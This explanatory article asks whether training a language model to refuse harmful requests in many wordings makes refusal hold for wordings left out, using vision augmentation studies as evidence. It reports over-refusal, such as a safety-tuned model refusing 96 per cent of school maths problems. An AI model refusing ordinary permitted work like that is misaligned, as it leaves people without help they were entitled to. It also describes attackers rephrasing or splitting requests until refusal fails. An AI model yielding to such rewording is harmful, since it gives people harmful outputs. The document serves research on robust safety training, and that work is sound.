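# Does adding surface variants to safety training data make refusal hold for variants that were left out?

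## What does augmentation teach a model, and what would count as going further?

In data augmentation, developers make altered copies of each training example and train a machine-learning model on both the copies and the originals, giving them all the same correct answer. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace related ideas back at least to 1992, when Baird built a program that computed degraded versions of an image. In safety training, a developer can show a language model harmful requests in several wordings, languages or spellings, pair every version with a refusal, and hope that the model will also refuse versions nobody thought to include.

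Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the altered copies teach the model. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat when shifted a few pixels to the left. Similarly, the question "What time does the library open on Sunday?" has the same answer when reworded as "On Sundays, when does the library open?" Both changes are surface transformations, which change an input's form but not its meaning, and so leave the right answer the same. A transformation family is a set of transformations of one kind, such as blurs, translations into other languages or respellings. The best-studied families in vision research are corruptions, which are low-level distortions such as noise, blur or fog that leave the object recognisable to people.

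A change that is superficial in one task can alter the correct answer in another. *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) gives the example of handwritten digits, where a large enough rotation turns a "6" into a "9". Similarly, a loose paraphrase of a harmful request can lose the harmful part, and then the right response is to help.

A model is invariant to a transformation if it gives the same answer whether or not the input has been transformed. Engineers can sometimes build invariance into a network's structure, as they have done for rotations of images. Paraphrase lacks the simple mathematical description that rotation has, so a model has to learn invariance to it from training data.

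### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on smaller, chosen datasets. Safety fine-tuning uses data that teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as a weighted sum of two penalties. The first, with weight α, applies when the model departs from a refusal on a harmful request, and the second, with weight 1 − α, applies when it departs from a helpful answer on a harmless one. Raising α makes the model more cautious but less useful.

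The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. A model that refuses any request containing the word "kill" will refuse this one too.

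*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whoever or whatever decides whether a response counts as a refusal. The judge may be a person, another model, or a simple search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which Xue and colleagues use. It isn't safe to compare refusal rates that come from different judges or different sets of requests.

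### What the training objective covers

With augmentation, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(gx),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an example and its right answer, drawn from the data distribution D. The transformation g is drawn with probabilities Q from G, the set of transformations that the developer chose for training. G normally includes the transformation that changes nothing, so that the originals stay in. The model's output for the transformed example gx is f_θ(gx), and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y. The two 𝔼 symbols are averages, over examples and over transformations. The formula uses y for the transformed example too, because it assumes that the transformation doesn't change the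 right answer.

When G is large, people sample transformations instead of computing the full average. Chen and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws a new random transformation for each example at each training step and updates the weights accordingly. They show that this amounts to minimising the averaged loss. Bouyahia and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to draw a fixed number n of transformations in advance, so that m examples become m × n.

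For refusal, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and g is some rewriting of the request. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack on a model's safety training in nearly the same terms, as a transformation that maps a base request to a new one. So the same rewriting can be an attack or an augmentation, depending on who picks it and when.

Let h be a held-out transformation, one used in testing but not included in G. Two models can give identical outputs on every input training could produce, while one refuses the harmful request hx and the other answers it, provided hx is not itself one of those inputs. The two models have equal training loss because the loss averages only over those inputs, so minimising it cannot favour the model that refuses.

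Behaviour on h still depends on the network's features, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as patterns the model has discovered automatically during training. If the features that drive refusal respond to what a request is asking for, and still do so when the request arrives in form h, refusal will carry over. If they respond to the surface form of the trained variants, it may not. Either set of features can reduce the training loss.

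Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, make the same point about images, with measurements. The classifiers they tested had trained on random crops of photographs, so small shifts were well inside G. Moving a test photograph by one pixel almost never changed the predicted label if the photograph resembled the training set, but did so close to 30 per cent of the time if it was unusual. They call this partial invariance, meaning that the network tolerates shifts of patterns like those it trained on, but not of every pattern. Their networks are old, and part of the problem was how those networks downsample images, but the dependence on similarity to the training set is hard to explain by downsampling alone.

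Safety fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Xue and colleagues had a language model remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping the rest of the wording. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, refused about 4 per cent of these cleaned-up requests before safety fine-tuning and 71 per cent after fine-tuning with α = 0.2. Refusals fell to 45 per cent as the cleaned-up requests were reworded to be less like the training data. This suggests the model had learned to refuse partly on the basis of harmless wording, although the most distant rewordings also lost some content, so the test does not isolate surface form. A model that relies on such wording may well fail to refuse harmful requests that lack it.

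### Three tests that are easy to confuse

"It works on held-out data" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

A new-example test applies a transformation seen in training to an example that was not. For a classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, the test uses new images of digits rotated within the same range. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the learned insensitivity to rotation generally extends to unseen test data. For refusal, the equivalent is a new harmful request in a language that was part of the safety training. In a harder version of the test, a network has seen some classes of object in every pose and others in only a few. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) examines when such a network will recognise, say, a chair from an angle it saw only for other objects.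 The same question arises for refusal when safety training includes translated requests about one type of harm but not another.

A new-member test uses a new transformation from a family the model saw in training. For example, the digits are rotated by 60 degrees, an angle not used in training, or the request is in a language that training left out although it included several others. Success would mean that the model has learned something common to the family.

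A new-family test uses variants from a family absent from the training set, such as fog after training on blurs, or respelling after training on translations. It bears most directly on the hope described at the start because its variants come closest to a form that nobody anticipated.

The line between the last two depends on how people group transformations, and a network may group them differently. Two types of image noise can look alike to a person, but a network trained on one can still fail on the other. So a result on "unseen transformations" means little unless we know what the training set contained and how close its nearest transformation was to the one tested.

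Researchers do mix these tests up. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 studies of how image models perform under natural distortions. Eighteen of the studies included corruptions in training, and in 10 of those 18 the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones. Those 10 studies ran a new-example test, which is a valid way to check whether augmentation does its basic job but doesn't measure performance on distortions left out of training.

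### Measuring how much carries over

A fall in the failure rate on a held-out transformation is hard to interpret alone. A drop of 15 points is impressive if 20 was the most that any training could achieve, and rather poor if 50 was within reach. The transferred share puts the improvement on a common scale:

$$\text{transferred share}=\frac{F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{aug}}}{F_{\text{before}}-F_{\text{direct}}}$$

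All three failure rates are measured on the same held-out transformation, with the same test requests and the same judge. For refusal of harmful requests, the failure rate is the attack success rate. F_before is the rate before augmentation, F_aug is the rate after augmentation with other transformations, and F_direct is the rate after training on the held-out transformation itself. The measure therefore needs three models, and the comparison is fairest when the augmented and directly trained models get similar amounts of training data.

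Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of harmful requests in some held-out form, and training directly on that form would reduce this to 10 per cent.

| Outcome of augmentation | Before | After augmentation | After direct training | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 60% | 10% | 10% | 50 / 50 = 1 |
| Partial transfer | 60% | 45% | 10% | 15 / 50 = 0.3 |
| No transfer | 60% | 60% | 10% | 0 / 50 = 0 |
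| Harm | 60% | 70% | 10% | −10 / 50 = −0.2 |

Training on the chosen forms can also make refusal worse on the held-out form. This can happen if the model learns to rely on cues peculiar to the chosen forms and relies less on whatever broader cue it used before.

The ratio becomes unstable when direct training lowers the failure rate only slightly. If the rate is 12 per cent before training, 9 after augmentation and 10 after direct training, the ratio is 1.5, even though augmentation did better by only one point, or two requests in a test set of 200. A high ratio can also accompany a high failure rate. If augmentation lowers the rate from 90 to 45 per cent and direct training lowers it to 40, the ratio is 0.9, but the augmented model still answers nearly half of the harmful requests. Studies should therefore report the raw rates alongside the ratio.

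They should appear alongside over-refusal rates too, because a model that refuses everything never fails on a harmful request. After Xue and colleagues safety fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with a general-purpose set of harmless examples, its attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 80 per cent to zero, but it also refused 96 per cent of the problems in GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. When they used a much smaller set of harmless examples, written to resemble the harmful ones, the attack success rate was 3 per cent and the model refused 1 per cent of the GSM-8K problems.

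In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a similar measure, "performance gap recovered", for a different problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it, the measure divides the strong model's improvement by the improvement it would achieve with correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) expresses the same idea as one reduction in error divided by another, which is the form used here.

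A similar, older measure comes from work on adversarial attacks, which are distortions optimised to fool a classifier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) divide a model's accuracy under an unfamiliar attack by the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack, then multiply by 100. They do not subtract the accuracy of a model with no defence, so such a model scored 14 on average across their six test attacks, whereas the transferred share would give it zero.

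### Why the untrained forms matter

Developers choose G and Q, but many users write prompts outside the developer's list with no bad intention. They mix languages, misspell, use slang or write in fragments. People who want a harmful answer depart from the list on purpose. Kang and colleagues point to online advertisers, who altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

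The training objective averages over transformations, but an attacker can try them one after another and keep whichever works. Suppose a model reliably refuses a request in 49 of 50 forms and answers it in the other. Its average failure rate is 2 per cent, but an attacker who tries all 50 forms gets the answer every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

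The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists refusal as one of several safeguards. Others include separate tools that detect harmful outputs, which may stop a harmful answer from reaching the user when refusal fails. But the detectors may also be trained models, and then the question of which variants their training covered applies to them too.

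## What happens when a vision network is trained on some distortions and tested on others?

By early 2017, researchers knew that noise and blur made image classifiers much less accurate, and that further training on noisy or blurred images recovered much of the lost accuracy. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether training on one distortion helped with another. They started with VGG16, a standard classifier at the time, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They fine-tuned one copy on Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, and another on Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. They chose this pair because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. Half of the training images stayed clean, and the distortion strength varied randomly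 among the rest.

They tested each network at ten strengths of each distortion and combined the results into a score. A score of 1 would mean that the network classified every image correctly at every strength. The table gives the networks' scores for four collections of images and the transferred share calculated from them. The failure rate is 1 minus the score, so the differences in the formula are the same size with either measure.

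| Images | Tested on | Clean training only | Trained on the other distortion | Trained on this distortion | Transferred share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | Blur | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | Noise | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | Blur | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | Noise | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Scene67 (indoor scenes) | Blur | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
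| Scene67 (indoor scenes) | Noise | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Blur | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | Noise | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.77 | −0.12 |

The shares average about 0.05, and none is above 0.15. The published scores have only two decimal places, and rounding alone could move a share by about 0.05, so several of these are hard to tell from zero. On the ImageNet images, training on blurred images seems to have made the network slightly worse on noisy ones.

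A single network trained on both distortions scored 0.77 on noise and 0.63 on blur for the ImageNet images, close to the 0.77 and 0.67 of the two specialists. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why the specialists did poorly on the distortion they weren't trained on. One set of weights could handle both, but nothing in training on one distortion required the network to learn the other. Dodge and Karam also found individual units that fine-tuning had apparently switched off, since a search could no longer find any image that activated them. Dropping units that noise makes unreliable would make sense for handling noise, but the same units might have been useful for blurred images.

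Their remedy was to keep three networks, one each for clean, noisy and blurred images, and to train a small additional network to set how much weight each gets for a given image. This did slightly better than the single network trained on both distortions. It still depends on a list of distortions drawn up beforehand, because none of the three networks is trained on any other kind.

### A larger experiment, with people for comparison

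Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the study that later work usually cites, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair, clock and truck, so that people and networks could do the same task. Each person saw a picture for 0.2 seconds, then patterned noise that limited further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The team collected 82,880 trials across twelve experiments, most with five or six participants.

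They first tested three well-known networks that had not been trained on the distortions. People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had their colours reversed. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors were also skewed towards certain labels. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, labelled almost everything a bottle.

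The team then trained networks with the 50-layer ResNet-50 design on distorted pictures, from scratch, starting with random weights. There were nine kinds of training picture: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blurred, high-pass filtered (which keeps edges and removes broad shading), phase-scrambled (which displaces the wave patterns that make up an image), rotated, and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount from a fixed range to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

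Nine networks were each trained on one kind of picture. Each beat the human participants on its own distortion, usually by a wide margin. On the other distortions, they were sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a network trained on ordinary colour pictures. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise stayed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

That last result is surprising because the two noises look much the same to a person. Other differences between the pictures can't explain it, since the team converted the images to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30 per cent before adding either noise. For these networks, going from one noise to the other was no easier than going from noise to blur, although anyone sorting distortions by eye would call it a new-member test and expect it to be easier.

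Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise and one other distortion, with each applied to half of the pictures. These networks did better than the single-distortion networks, including on a few distortions that neither half of their training contained. But they also trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, while the single-distortion networks trained for 100, a problem that Geirhos and colleagues point out. A network trained on uniform noise alone for 200 epochs also beat its 100-epoch counterpart, so the extra training, rather than the added variety, may account for much of the gain.

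### Leaving one distortion out

The most informative networks were trained on every kind of picture except one distortion. This is close to a developer's real situation, in which the training data covers many variants but misses one. One network's training left out uniform noise, and another's left out salt-and-pepper noise. Each network was trained on eight kinds of picture, including ordinary colour photographs, and reached high accuracy on all eight.

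The network was between 11 and 14 per cent accurate on the noise left out of its training. Guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25 per cent, and a specialist network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent. Both networks trained for 200 epochs, so too little training is not an obvious explanation for the low accuracy.

To turn these figures into a transferred share we need a failure rate from before augmentation. The networks that had not trained on a given noise were all close to chance on it, so chance is a reasonable starting point, and it corresponds to a failure rate of 93.75 per cent. With 70 per cent as the specialist's accuracy, the two ends of the range are

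$$\frac{93.75-89}{93.75-30}\approx 0.07\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{93.75-86}{93.75-30}\approx 0.12$$

Training on eight other kinds of picture, including one with a noise that people find very similar to the missing one, gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of training on the missing noise. The true share is probably a little lower, because the network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent and an ordinary network may have started slightly above chance.

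There is also a possible bias in the opposite direction. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, note that the 2018 study trained and tested its networks on the same object photographs. A specialist might therefore have done well partly because it had been trained on those photographs under similar noise. But if a specialist had scored only 40 per cent on new photographs, the share would still lie between 0.14 and 0.23, even without lowering the scores of the other two networks, which had the same advantage.

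A more serious limit is that the team left out only two of the nine kinds of picture, and chose the two on which untrained networks did worst. They did not, for example, train one network on everything except blur and another on everything except rotation. The experiment shows that a network trained on a varied set can fail almost completely on a kind of picture left out of its training, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

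### What people's performance can and cannot show

Geirhos and colleagues treat human performance as proof that better performance is possible. They observe that people recognise a friend through falling confetti even if they have never seen someone through confetti before. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), notes that people still identified 50 to 60 per cent of pictures at a level of uniform noise where all three standard networks did no better than guessing. The pictures must still have contained enough information to identify the object, and one visual system could use it while also coping with many other distortions.

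It is much harder to say how people acquired this ability. According to the 2018 study, people had clearly had no exposure to many of the exact manipulations in the tests. That is true, but they had seen similar distortions. Nobody grows up looking at phase-scrambled photographs, but everyone has seen things out of focus, in fog, in poor light, through a dirty window, on a badly tuned television or from odd angles. A fair comparison would need people whose visual experience was as narrow as the network's training set, and there are no such people.

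In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), Dodge and Karam asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart in noisy and blurred pictures. People did far better than networks, even networks fine-tuned on the same distortion, but Dodge and Karam acknowledged that the participants had seen noise and blur before. In a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), they argued that it is unfair to compare people with networks that have never trained on distorted images. This time they showed people pictures from easier categories for only a tenth of a second. Fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion strengths and fell behind at the highest.

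Jang and colleagues suggest, based on their own experiments and earlier research, that human robustness to noise comes at least partly from experience. In the research they cite, children became considerably better at recognising objects in noise between the ages of three and five, and adults did better still. With practice, adults can also get much better at telling faces apart in noise.

This weakens one common reading of the 2018 results, that people generalise to new distortions and networks do not. Part of the human advantage may be a larger and more varied training set. The comparison among networks doesn't depend on how well people do, and 11 to 14 per cent is low beside the specialist's 70. For salt-and-pepper noise, the team had no formal human measurements, only an informal impression that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

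### Whether the result held up

In their 2023 review, Wichmann and Geirhos stand by the original finding of "little to no generalisation to other distortions". Both worked on the 2018 study, so their review is not independent confirmation. They also report that newer networks are much more robust, based on *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). That study tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images and compared them with 90 people over 85,120 trials. The best networks equalled or beat people on most of the sets, but no network came close to people on blurred images. The size of the training set made the biggest difference, and vision transformers, a newer design, did better than older designs given the same amount of data.

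The 2021 results answer a different question from the 2018 result, so they do not overturn it. The 2018 study controlled what each network was trained on and deliberately left out one distortion. The 2021 study tested finished networks, many of them trained on enormous collections of photographs, and did not repeat the leave-one-out design. This difference matters for large pretrained models because, as Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C*, pictures gathered from the web already include blur, noise and compression faults. A good score on those distortions may therefore only reflect training on them.

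The 2021 study tested three networks trained with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled pictures that augments them with random crops, changes of colour and Gaussian blur. On uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, they did clearly better than the study's other networks trained without labels. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with networks trained with labels on the same augmentations. Those networks behaved just like the SimCLR ones, so the augmentations were responsible for the improvement. Changes of colour might plausibly prepare a network for low contrast, but none of the augmentations adds noise. Without a specialist for comparison, we can't work out a transferred share, but it was evidently not zero.

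The same study also tested five networks trained on images altered by adversarial attacks. The more strongly a network had been trained this way, the worse it handled random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half.

The clearest disagreement with the 2018 result comes from Jang and colleagues. They worked mainly with VGG-19, a network close to the one Dodge and Karam had used, and tested it on new photographs. After training on both Gaussian noise and a cloud-like noise with larger patches, the network recognised objects in either kind better than all 20 human participants. This supports the earlier claim that networks can surpass people on distortions they have trained on. When the network trained on only one of the two, the improvement did not carry over to the other, which also matches the earlier pattern. But the network trained on Gaussian noise also did well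 on salt-and-pepper noise, where the 2018 networks had failed after training on uniform noise.

The two studies differ in several ways, and no single experiment isolates the effect of each difference. Noise strength may partly explain their different results. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got noise training to help with other corruptions, and they remark that the 2018 study used far heavier noise than theirs. Heavy noise can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues still saw transfer after training on pictures that were four-fifths noise and one-fifth photograph. Their training also included clean pictures, but so did the training of the 2018 networks trained on everything except one type of noise.

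Jang's network also had a different starting point. It could already recognise objects when its noise training began, whereas the 2018 networks learned objects and distortions together from random weights. A network that already has useful features may need to change less to cope with noise, and so may keep more of the features that help with other distortions. This explanation is plausible, but the type of noise also differed, and Gaussian noise may prepare a network for salt-and-pepper noise better than uniform noise does. Starting from a pretrained network is not enough by itself, since Dodge and Karam did so and found almost no transfer between noise and blur.

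Jang and colleagues also found that a version of their network trained on both noises and all 1,000 ImageNet categories was better than a standard one at identifying vehicles in 102 real photographs taken in rain, snow or fog. Training on the cloud-like noise alone improved accuracy on high-pass filtered pictures but reduced it somewhat on blurred ones. Training on both noises kept the improvement without reducing accuracy on blurred pictures.

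## Why does augmentation help with some unseen corruptions and not others?

Training on Gaussian noise prepared Jang's network for salt-and-pepper noise, but training on uniform noise did not prepare the 2018 networks for it. Results like these are hard to reconcile by studying one pair of distortions at a time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave researchers a shared test with many distortions, called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs kept back from training, in four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. A smaller version, CIFAR-10-C, does the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

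Under the benchmark's rule, researchers should not train on its 15 corruptions, because they would then overestimate how robust their networks are. They may train on other distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich give uniform noise as an example, although the test includes three other types of noise. A corruption therefore counts as unseen if that exact corruption is missing from the training data, even if a very similar one is included.

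In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) followed the rule strictly. They took a standard list of image operations, such as rotating, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels, and removed everything that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness. They used no noise or blur. For each training picture, AugMix builds three chains of one to three random operations, blends the results with random weights, and then blends that mixture with the original. An extra loss term penalises the network if its predictions differ between the original and two such mixtures. The average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 28.4 to 12.4 per cent, and one network they examined in detail improved on every corruption at every severity.

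AugMix had prepared networks for 15 corruptions that were technically unseen. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suspected a simpler explanation for part of the gain. They trained several networks, each on a single type of operation, overlaying altered copies of a picture as AugMix does. They then tested all the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained on geometric operations clearly beat a network trained on clean pictures, while those trained on colour changes did no better than it.

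The likely reason is that removing the blur operation from the list still left blurred-looking pictures in the training data. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph makes it look as if it was taken with a moving camera.

### Measuring how alike two transformations are

Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure this resemblance without relying on the eye. They first described each transformation t by a list of numbers, its feature vector:

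$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here f̂(x) is the activity in the last hidden layer of a classifier when it receives picture x. The classifier was trained with only the usual minor augmentations, so it was not specially adapted to the transformations being compared. Subtracting f̂(x) removes most of what is particular to the picture and leaves the change that t made. Averaging over a fixed sample of pictures D_S (100 for CIFAR-10) gives the change that t typically makes. Two transformations are close if their vectors are close, even if they alter quite different pixels.

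An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so the next step is to compare a whole collection with one corruption. Averaging the vectors in the collection and measuring the distance from that average to the corruption works badly. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, a coloured relative of salt-and-pepper noise, and testing them on impulse noise. As the proportion of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error barely changed until almost no noise was left.

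They therefore used the distance from the corruption to the nearest transformation in the collection, which they call the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here p_a is the augmentation method, and A is a sample of transformations drawn from it (100,000 in the experiments). The corruption p_c also varies from picture to picture, so its vector is an average over 100 random versions.

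Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The corruption is at (3, 4), and the augmentation method produces transformations at (−3, −3), (0, 0) and (3, 3). Their average is (0, 0), which is 5 away from the corruption, but the nearest transformation is only 1 away. A varied method can therefore produce transformations close to many corruptions even when their average is close to none of them.

Mintun and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts error. They used every subset of AugMix's nine operations, five geometric and four colour-related, as an augmentation scheme, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 schemes. For each corruption, they compared the networks' errors with the schemes' distances from that corruption using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the schemes rank in the same order by distance and by error, and about 0 when the two rankings are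 unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). Computing the vectors with a different network gave much the same pattern.

The correlation across subsets could arise because a scheme with more operations will usually come closer to any given corruption and may also produce a better network for unrelated reasons. Some results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Adding solarising, which puts bright pixels into a picture, brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts did the reverse. In both cases, the error tended to be lower on the corruption that the scheme had moved closer to.

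### Why a few similar samples are enough

Mintun and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that selected training transformations by their distance from the test corruptions. They sampled 100,000 transformations from AugMix and ranked them by closeness to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, making sure that the closest ones included near matches for each corruption and severity. They then trained networks on small fixed subsets made up of the closest transformations, the most distant ones, or a random selection. The variety of available operations was the same for all three, since every transformation was built from the same nine operations.

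About 1,000 random transformations did as well as ordinary AugMix training, which would use about five million. When the closest transformations were chosen, about 100 were enough to beat ordinary AugMix by about one percentage point. Choosing the most distant ones made performance about five points worse.

Most of the benefit comes from having some similar examples in training, and adding more helps little. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' ability to learn from rare examples. This is plausible because even if only one in a hundred of AugMix's five million augmented pictures resembled motion blur, the network would still train on 50,000 such pictures. Once it classifies the common variants correctly, the rare ones make up more of the remaining loss, so training continues to adjust the weights for them.

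A developer can therefore add many dissimilar transformations with little loss of performance on the existing ones. But the same finding makes exclusion rules hard to enforce, because removing the named corruption, and even most others that look like it, may still leave enough similar examples to train on.

### Testing on corruptions unlike the old ones

If resemblance explains much of the progress on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither ImageNet-C nor the augmentations that do well on it. Mintun and colleagues built such a test, called ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common photo filters and types of noise. They then compared sets of ten that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training, and chose the ten corruptions that added most to a set's distance from ImageNet-C. These include a checkerboard that hides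 parts of the picture, scattered sparkles, concentric waves and a distortion like light refracted through water. They fixed the procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed on the new benchmark.

Patch Gaussian is a useful comparison with AugMix because it is so narrow. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, add Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square in each training picture. Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C, so part of the method's success there comes from training on a corruption that is in the test. They report that on a version of ImageNet-C with 12 corruptions, Patch Gaussian reduced the average relative error of a ResNet-50 by 12.8 per cent, but by only 3.1 per cent on the nine corruptions that are not noise. The three types of noise therefore account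 for about four-fifths of the improvement.

The table compares these two methods with five others that Mintun and colleagues tested. AutoAugment applies a mixture of operations that an automated search selected for accuracy on clean pictures. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in other visual styles. DeepAugment distorts a picture's representation inside a second network. Adversarial noise training, from Rusak and colleagues, finds the most damaging noise and trains on it. Standard training gave an error of 58.1 per cent on ImageNet-C and 57.7 per cent on ImageNet-C-bar.

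| Augmentation | Error reduction on ImageNet-C (points) | Error reduction on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.41 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 0.55 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 0.58 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.60 |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

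Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on the old benchmark, but on the new one AugMix's gain is almost five times as large. Patch Gaussian, the narrow method, keeps about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix, AutoAugment and both versions of DeepAugment keep more than half. Stylized-ImageNet is the exception among the methods one would call broad. The three methods tested on CIFAR-10 ranked in the same order, although Patch Gaussian kept a third of its gain there.

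The last column shows only how far a score on the first benchmark overstates the benefit on the second. Calculating the transferred share would require networks trained directly on the new corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues did not train any. A gain of 5.3 points might therefore be most of what training could achieve on ImageNet-C-bar or a small part of it. The three networks that used DeepAugment or adversarial noise training came from other groups, which used different training settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

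The new corruptions don't seem to be harder for robust networks in general, so general difficulty is a poor explanation for the table. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as a newer design or far more training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, one did equally well on both, and one did 1.1 points worse. None dropped as Patch Gaussian did. The control is imperfect because one of the five, Noisy Student, does use augmentation as part of its training.

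The gains behind these averages also varied widely among the ten corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 31 points on noise made of a single wave pattern, but by only about 2 on one of the two sparkle corruptions. Every method reduced the error on blue-noise samples, a speckled pattern, often by a wide margin. Without blue-noise samples and the checkerboard, the error would have been 57.4 per cent with standard training, 57.2 with Patch Gaussian and 57.3 with AutoAugment, even though AutoAugment has the highest figure in the last column. AugMix would still have reduced the error by 3.1 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix by 7.6. The ranking of broad over narrow augmentation is fairly secure at the extremes, but the exact shares depend heavily on which ten corruptions were tested.

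### Where the distance measure fails

Blue-noise samples are also a problem for the theory. They were included in the new benchmark because they were far from ImageNet-C by the measure, yet methods that did well on the old benchmark helped with them a great deal. Mintun and colleagues point out that the pattern resembles impulse noise, but with dark specks instead of bright ones, and suggest that the measure didn't capture this similarity. They may well be right. But the measure was meant to replace judgements by eye, and if researchers can overrule it after seeing the results, they can explain almost any result by similarity.

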